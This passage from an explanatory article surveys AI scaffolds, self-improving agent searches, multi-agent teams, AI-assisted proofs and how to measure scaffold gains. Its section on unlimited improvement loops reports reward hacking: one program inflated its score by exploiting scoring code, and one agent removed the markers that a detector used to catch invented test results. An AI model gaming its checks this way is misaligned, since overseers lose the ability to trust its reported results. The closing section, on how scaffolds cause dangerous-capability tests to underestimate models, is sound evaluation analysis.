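Later systems mostly change how the search chooses and edits agents. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the performance of its clade, which includes its descendants, so an agent with a mediocre score may still be a good parent if its descendants do well. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a program given the exact value of this clade measure could imitate a Gödel machine. A real search has to estimate the value from the descendants tested so far. Live-SWE-agent skips the separate search and changes its own scaffold, mainly its tools, while working on a software issue.

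In August 2026, *Mendel Gödel Machine* proposed basing each edit on more than one failed attempt. The agent compares results across several tasks and lines of descent, which helps it identify a feature that made a difference and copy it to another line. A scaffold evolved with a Qwen model scored 96.9% on Polyglot when run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This shows that the scaffold works with a different model, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also far stronger than the models of 2025. Measuring how much evolution added would require DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score with the original scaffold, before any evolution.

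A scaffold can also hinder a model. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* notes that the reasoning model o3-mini-high scored 87% on its own, and suggests that scaffolding may interrupt a strong model's chain of thought.

### A larger set of points, from score to program

A model can also evolve solutions to one problem without changing its scaffold. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, does this by searching over programs. One of its results concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each digit being 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. There are 6,561 lists of eight digits, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496 of them.

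The researchers wrote a fixed program that ranks all the lists, then goes down the ranking and keeps each list unless it would complete a forbidden triple. The score is the number of lists kept. The language model writes only the function that assigns the ranks.

Suppose the first version gives every list the same rank, so the program takes them in counting order. It keeps 00000000 and 00000001, but has to reject 00000002, because the last digits add up to 3. Every other list that contains a 2 fails the same way, and the program keeps exactly the lists made of 0s and 1s. There are 2⁸ of them, so the score is 256.

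FunSearch then gives the model two earlier functions, the better one last, and prompts it to write a further improvement. Ordinary code runs each new function, discards any that fail and stores the rest by score. Several populations evolve separately, and good functions from one can replace a population with lower scores. One function led to a cap set of 512 lists. A computer can confirm this result independently of the model by checking every pair of lists.

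The model only had to write a better function now and then. It did not have to recognise a good cap set either, because the score determined which functions to keep. The score was also useful long before the search succeeded, since it ranked a set of 450 above one of 400.

A ranking function is also easier to learn from than a list of 512 entries. The researchers noticed a symmetry in functions for a related problem, restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry, and obtained a further result about cap sets with many digits.

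AlphaEvolve (2025), Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, edits whole programs instead of a single short function. One program it found led to a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice.

Mathematicians later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the remaining eight. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, noted that an expert might have obtained any one of these results with enough time; AlphaEvolve's advantage was that it covered so many areas at once.

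### Sixteen agents write a compiler

Models can also organise work during a single task. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in early 2026, in which sixteen Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a program that translates C source code into processor instructions. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most test suites.

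No agent was in charge. Each one worked in a loop:

1. It looked for something to do, usually the next obvious problem.
2. It claimed the task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced one of them to choose another.
3. It did the work, merged its changes with those of the other agents and deleted the file.
4. A new session started with an empty context window and read the project's notes to find out where things stood.

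This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which is effectively one enormous test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault was in the selected files, and further tests could narrow it down. This let the agents work on bugs in different files. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were both in the selection, so finding them required an additional search over pairs.

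The agents organised the routine work themselves, but Carlini worked out how to divide the hardest part. Carlini also chose the overall design, put individual agents in charge of duplicate code, speed and documentation, and spent most of the effort on tests. The tests had to be nearly perfect, because Claude would otherwise solve the wrong problem.

Progress slowed as the compiler grew, and new features often broke old ones. The code for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs had to fit in 32 kilobytes, but the compiler's output took more than 60, so it calls GCC for that stage. Even with every optimisation switched on, the compiler produces less efficient programs than GCC does with none. When Carlini gave the same project to earlier models, Opus 4.5 could write a compiler that passed large test suites but not one that could build large real projects, and the Opus 4 models before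 it barely managed a working compiler.

Shared files and locks suit current models partly because they minimise contact between agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents later repeated the Fermat proof with one lead, 999 helpers and a shared database.

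### Sixty subagents and the zeta function

Thousands of tests can measure progress on a compiler, but an open mathematical problem may show no sign of progress until someone has a proof. The points where the zeta function equals zero encode how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the relevant zeros lie on a single line. By 2026 mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do.

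Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that an unreleased Claude model had raised this figure to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas in a first session, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each worked on an assignment. The subagents wrote hundreds of Python scripts, ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and refereed one another's work. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens.

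Claude then had subagents search for counterexamples, look through 54 papers to see whether the result was already known, and prove it again from scratch. Sumner contributed little beyond encouragement, such as "keep going".

Anthropic says the central idea combines several existing lines of research and treats zeros on and off the line together. The subagents could try many approaches in parallel and test each one in depth. But the second session also included more encouragement, and a second attempt might have succeeded anyway, so comparing the two sessions doesn't isolate the effect of the subagents.

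Reviews by copies of one model are also weaker than reviews by independent experts, because the copies may share blind spots. According to Anthropic's annotated record of one subagent, its "referees" were subagents from the same session. Two Anthropic mathematicians examined the proof, and Claude and another employee produced a version that Lean accepted.

### The Riemann hypothesis and quantum speedups

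Anthropic did not expect the methods of August to lead to a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis. But on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof written with Claude in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled it, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement, and several independent checkers had accepted it.

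*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's description of how the mathematician and the model divided the work. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and identified the corresponding situation for the real problem. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge. For example, Claude suggested how many copies of a construction called a theta lift the argument should chain together. The quoted passages do not mention a team of agents, so they provide no evidence that one was necessary.

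*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) repeats a contrast from Quanta Magazine. Alpöge and Claude worked together for months, with an expert repeatedly steering, whereas most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Important results can therefore be produced with very different amounts of outside structure.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, proved the same month, concerns polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. It states that if the value varies noticeably, at least one input must have a noticeable influence on it, however many inputs there are. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that quantum computers therefore cannot have the dramatic advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data that they have on some highly structured problems.

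*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) is a first-hand account from the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI). Its research system ran "instances" of a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof, which Lean accepted, on the third day. The system then worked on related problems and improved the result twice in the process. PSI's description of the run does not explain how the instances shared the work, so the proof can be credited only to the system as a whole, not to a particular way of organising one.

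### Could the loop continue without limit?

If a better scaffold makes a model better at writing scaffolds, each round of improvement starts from a higher level. The total improvement can still be limited, even over endless rounds, if the gains keep shrinking. For example, a scaffold that starts at 20% and gains 15 points, then 7.5, then 3.75 and so on, halving each time, will never get past 50%. For the gains not to shrink like this, the score must remain trustworthy, the scaffold must have room for improvement, and the model must keep finding useful changes even though its weights stay fixed.

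A loop of this kind selects for a higher score, whether or not the program has improved at the intended task. One program in the *Self-Taught Optimizer* experiments achieved an "accuracy" of over 1,000% by returning its answers in a form that the scoring code mishandled. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers tried to reduce how often agents invented results for tests they had not run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detection code looked for. As with best-of-N sampling, more attempts make this problem worse.

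The size of a cap set and the result of a proof checker are much harder to cheat, but most goals have no such score. A fixed benchmark also leaves less room for improvement as scores rise. A scaffold that scores 96.9% on Polyglot can gain at most 3.1 more points, so continuing the loop would require harder problems with equally reliable tests.

How much a scaffold can still improve depends on where it started. An agent with two tools can gain a lot from a better editor, but only once. According to the theory of recursive models, no arrangement within the same bounds can solve more problems than plain calls and returns. A new arrangement can still be much cheaper or more reliable, which matters a great deal in practice, but these gains are also limited, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and a task that needs at least one model call can't cost less than that call.

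The fixed weights limit how often the model proposes something better. Suppose the first improvement takes ten samples on average, and each further one is ten times as rare. Six improvements take about 1.1 million samples, and the seventh takes another ten million. The loop can still find improvements, but they soon take too many samples to be practical. GPT-3.5's failure to improve its improver suggests that a model can even be too weak to start. Carlini's agents stalled when, in Carlini's view, they had nearly reached the limit of Opus 4.6's abilities.

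A system can still gain knowledge while its model's weights stay fixed. FunSearch's store of functions contains information from a very large number of test runs, none of which was in the model's weights. Each prompt includes some of that information, so the system can reach results that the model would practically never produce in a single call. The same is true of an archive of agents or a library of proved lemmas. This is the best reason to expect such loops to keep producing discoveries for a long time where scores are exact. It doesn't imply that discoveries will accelerate, because finding a larger cap set does not make the model any better at finding the next one.

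Some discoveries do feed back into the model. AlphaEvolve found faster code for an operation used in training Gemini, the family of models it runs on, which shortened Gemini's training time by 1%. A loop that includes training is no longer limited by fixed weights, but each full round takes a new training run instead of a few hours of tests.

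## How much of the gain is due to the scaffold

When a scaffold raises a benchmark score from 20% to 50%, better organisation may account for only part of the increase. The rest may come from extra model calls, running code, or advice that people wrote into the prompts.

### What to hold fixed

To measure what the organisation itself adds, an experiment has to give the scaffold and its baseline the same:

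- **Model.** A newer model might do better even without the scaffold.
- **Inference compute.** The baseline can spend it on repeated samples or longer chains of thought.
- **Tools.** If the scaffold can run code or search the web, the baseline needs to be able to as well.
- **Verifier.** If tests select the scaffold's answer, they should also select among the baseline's samples.
- **Human knowledge.** Worked examples and hints about how to split the task belong in both prompts.

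An invented example shows how a scaffold's 40-point lead can shrink. The scaffold solves 70 of 100 problems in every row, while the baseline gets one more advantage with each row.

| Baseline | Problems solved | Scaffold's lead |
|---|---|---|
| An older model, one call | 30 | 40 |
| The same model as the scaffold, one call | 42 | 28 |
| Also the same compute, spent on 20 samples and a majority vote | 50 | 20 |
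| Also code execution | 57 | 13 |
| Also the scaffold's tests, which replace the vote | 64 | 6 |
| Also the scaffold's hints | 67 | 3 |

A lead of three on 100 problems could easily be due to chance. The order of the rows also affects how much credit each factor gets. For instance, the tests would add nothing to a baseline with only one sample, because there would be no other samples to choose from. Someone who only wants the problems solved still gets the full 40 points, whichever factors produce them.

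Equal compute can mean several things. Wei and colleagues note that reported gains from search often mix together model size, the compute used for evaluation and the compute used to check answers. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) compared single customer-service agents with teams. In a pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Matching total tokens would mostly have penalized the team for reading copies of the same prompt, so they matched only the tokens that the models wrote.

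### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a programming test are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such improvements into a common unit, the amount of training compute that would have had the same effect:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C.
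2. Measure its performance with the scaffold or other enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to perform as well without the enhancement.
4. Divide the two:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, GPT-3.5 in a scaffold called LATS, which is related to Monte Carlo tree search, did better on the programming benchmark HumanEval than GPT-4 did with a few worked examples in its prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took ten times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 10. Their estimates from 2023 include:

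| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference compute, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| LATS on HumanEval | Over 10 | About 80 times |
| Best of 100 answers, chosen by a trained verifier, in mathematics | Over 26 | 200 times |
| Tree of Thoughts | Not enough data | 100 times |

They took the scores from other papers and have little confidence in any single figure. A second estimate for LATS, on a question-answering test, was about 400, but it relied on a trend fitted to two data points. The measure also doesn't work when the plain model can't do a task at all. A gain of 10 on one benchmark is less useful than ten times the training compute, which would usually help with many other tasks.

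The ratio leaves out the extra inference compute, which can outweigh the training compute saved. Suppose a scaffold has a gain of 10 and uses 80 times as much compute per answer. The alternative, a model trained with ten times the compute, might have about three times as many weights and so use about three times as much compute per answer. Under these assumptions, the scaffold uses less compute overall only if producing all the answers with the original model and no scaffold would take less than about 12% of the compute used to train that model. A scaffold like this makes sense for a few valuable problems but not for a service with millions of users.

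### Teams and single agents

Many current scaffolds divide a task among several agents, which usually increases computation. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that sends helpers to search in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the helpers, the system scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on an internal test. One task was to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The helpers could look up different companies at the same time, while the single agent searched one company at a time and failed.

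Anthropic attributes the success of such systems mainly to using enough tokens. On a different test, BrowseComp, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and teams about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic doesn't report results for a single agent given as many tokens as a team, so we can't tell how much of the 90.2% gain would remain at equal compute. A single agent might also struggle to use that many tokens, because its context window would fill up.

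The prompts also contained a good deal of human knowledge. Early versions started as many as 50 helpers for simple questions, so the developers added rules to the prompts, such as using one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, and two to four helpers for a comparison.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using the same prompts and tools. It tested nine models from 2025 or earlier on six benchmarks. The table shows the change in score relative to a single agent, from the worst kind of team to the best.

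| Benchmark | Task | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information in web pages | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with many tools | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software issues | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft | Making items in Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

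Financial analysis can be divided into separate tasks, such as studying news reports and company filings, and the best kind of team raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, so only the third agent's work needed a separate agent. The messages between them used up much of the budget.

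The worst results on PlanCraft and BrowseComp-Plus came from teams whose agents worked independently and whose answers were joined without comparison or a vote. These results reflect the poor way of combining answers more than the effect of working in parallel. The compute was also not perfectly equal. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of rounds, but by their measure of overhead, teams needed 58% to 515% more turns than a single agent.

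Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict when adding agents helps. In simplified form, the effect is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 z

where z is the single agent's score, in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero at z = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%. Above that, extra agents tend to do more harm than good. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 new cases. However, Yang and Shi point out that each case had only 20 tasks, and that the part of the formula that produces the threshold is no longer statistically significant after a correction for related results.

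Yang and Shi tested the rule in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations, with a limit on how many tokens each system could write. The team scored 28 points lower than the single agent on average. In two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, it scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens. But the team was poorly built, since its planner couldn't see the descriptions of the tools and another agent didn't follow about three quarters of its orders to change data exactly as they were written. Yang and Shi had prepared a fix but did not run the full experiment with it.

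*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, a theoretical paper, treats the choice as one between strengthening one agent and running many on a fixed budget. Suppose one agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, ten points better than guessing, and that this advantage grows in proportion to compute raised to the power β. If nine agents each get a ninth of the compute and make independent errors, their majority vote is right about 64% of the time when β is 0.25, but only 55% when β is 0.75. Splitting the budget helps when a single agent gains little from more compute, which in this example means β below about 0.4. Correlated errors make the team's result worse.

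Larger teams also take more tokens to coordinate. On web development tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Teams of agents usually cost more than single agents, but a better scaffold can reduce the cost. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple 2D games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

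OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on these games. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

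ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, now reports results for both kinds of set-up. Its standard one lets a model carry forward notes of its own choosing, and the adapted one also preserves the reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for different levels of reasoning effort, on games that are not public:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
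|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted set-up and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

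Extra computation can't explain these gaps, because the adapted runs cost less. The adapted set-up also adds no game-specific hints or checks on the model's moves. It mostly lets the model see its earlier reasoning, which OpenAI trains its models to work with and the standard set-up leaves out. With that reasoning available, thinking harder at each turn made almost no difference to the score, but in the standard set-up, going from low to maximum effort raised it by 45 points.

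ARC Prize defends the standard set-up as a fair way to compare companies. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize gave this reason for leaving out provider-specific settings when OpenAI published its own results. ARC Prize now treats the standard set-up as a measure of how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the provider-specific set-up as a measure of how well each model does with the features its developer built for it. Comparing scores across the two set-ups is misleading. The rise from GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% to GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% reflects both a new model and a new set-up. When both models used the standard set-up, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

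A third set-up, PRO-LONG, also let GPT-6 Astra run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find routes, one for combat and one to predict patrols. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, because the people it tested had no such tools.

### Do the gains last?

One view is that scaffolds are temporary because the next model can do the same work unaided. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% in July 2026 with retained reasoning and compaction, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September in the standard set-up, although the games were not the same. Pokémon FireRed no longer requires an elaborate scaffold either, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 have both finished it using only images of the screen.

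The other view is that better models make scaffolds useful for harder problems. Carlini's agents could not write a C compiler that built large real programs until they ran on Opus 4.6. Recursive calls raised the average score of the newer Qwen3.8-27B by nearly ten points but slightly lowered that of the older Qwen3-30B. Yang and Shi also cite work that found that small models fail to collaborate below a minimum level of ability.

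The two views are compatible. A new model may match what an old one did with a scaffold and still gain from the scaffold itself. The *DreamProver* experiments, which ran the same theorem-proving scaffolds on successive models, show both effects:

| Reasoning model | Theorems added by Hilbert | Theorems added by DreamProver |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 141 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 39 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 65 |

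On its own, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 116 of the 303 theorems, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro with Hilbert (107) but fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro with DreamProver (157). Both scaffolds added less to the stronger models. Having fewer theorems left to prove does not fully explain the decline, because Hilbert's share of the theorems that the model could not prove alone also fell, from 32% to 11%. The strongest model in a scaffold still achieved the best result, 181 theorems.

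The ARC-AGI-3 results do not follow this pattern. The adapted set-up added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 37 for GPT-6 Astra and 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The last two gains brought the scores to almost 100%, so they could hardly have been larger. Researchers would need harder games to test whether retained reasoning helps the next model even more.

Comparisons across many models can also make gains seem to shrink as models get stronger, even when they don't. Suppose a team and a single agent both have a true success rate of 50%. On a small test, the team appears to lose ten points if the single agent scores 60% by luck, and to gain ten if it scores 40%. Plotting the gain against the single agent's score then gives a downward slope through chance alone. Yang and Shi avoided this by measuring each model's ability on other tasks. Their estimate still sloped downward, but the margin of error was too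 wide to rule out a flat or rising line.

Progress in models sets a demanding pace for scaffolds to match. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of the mostly software-related tasks that models can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. They measure length by how long a skilled person would take. If a scaffold makes tasks g times as long possible, its head start over the trend is

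3.6 × log₂ g months

Doubling the length equals 3.6 months of progress on the trend, tripling it about six months, and a tenfold increase about a year. But if the scaffold helps the next model by the same factor, its users stay ahead by the same amount of time. The trend itself reflects both models and scaffolds, because a model needs some scaffold to work on a software project at all.

Few scaffold experiments report gains in this unit, and the conversion makes little sense for other kinds of task. With voting, GPT-4.1 mini made more than a thousand times as many consecutive correct moves in Towers of Hanoi as would be expected without it. This formula would convert that gain to a head start of about three years, but following a given rule for a million moves is very different from completing a long software project.

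### Training the gain into the model

Distillation can also make a scaffold's gain part of the model. Developers run the scaffold on many problems, keep the good answers, and train a model to produce them in a single call. Wei and colleagues contrast this with ordinary search, where a score guides work on one problem but the model doesn't change. Iterated amplification repeats the process, using each improved model in the next round.

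Suppose each answer from a scaffold takes as much compute as 80 single calls, and distillation needs 100,000 of these answers as training examples. Producing the examples then takes as much compute as eight million calls. If the trained model can match the scaffold in one call, it saves 79 calls per question, so the savings equal the compute used for the examples after about 101,000 questions. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training a small model on a larger one's detailed explanations gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 10, using about 2.5% of the original training compute and no extra compute per answer.

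A model can absorb only some things in this way. The theory of single passes implies that no amount of training can compress every long calculation into a direct answer, so the model may still have to write out the steps. Facts from a web search go out of date once they are in the weights. A proof checker can help select training examples, but the trained model can still make mistakes that the checker would have caught. Training on wrong answers that passed a weak test teaches the model to repeat them.

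A new model may do well without a scaffold because its developers trained it on the output of an older model that used one. This distillation complicates the claim that the new model no longer needs a scaffold. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues listed chain of thought in 2023 as a way of prompting a finished model, but reasoning models now learn to write long chains of thought in training.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

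Developers test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, and use the results to decide which safeguards it needs. A low score shows only that the model did badly in the set-up they used. Suppose a test of a dangerous ability gave the same scores as ARC-AGI-3, which is harmless, and safeguards were required above 50%. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra would have been judged safe in the standard set-up, where it scored 38.6%, although the same weights scored 98.4% in the adapted one.

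Running too few attempts in a test can have the same effect. If a model succeeds at an attack 1% of the time, ten test runs will probably all fail. An attacker who can make several hundred attempts will probably succeed, and in a computer break-in it is often obvious which attempt worked.

Other people may also build better scaffolds after the test. Davidson and colleagues point out that this is much cheaper than training a leading model, so far more people can do it. They describe tests from 2023 in which four agents could find a password in a set of files but none could create a Bitcoin wallet, though a fifth agent might still succeed.

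They therefore suggest a safety buffer, introducing safeguards before a model's measured abilities reach the dangerous level. Choosing the buffer's size is difficult. The Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on software issues by about 40 points, so a 30-point buffer would have been too small, though a test that started from a stronger scaffold would have needed a smaller one. Testers can reduce the uncertainty by using the best available scaffold and as much compute as a determined attacker could afford.

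A test can also overstate the danger if it gives the model something an attacker would not have, such as expert hints or an exact check on each step of making a weapon. Testers therefore have to decide whose resources to imitate, and report the tools, hints and number of attempts along with the score.
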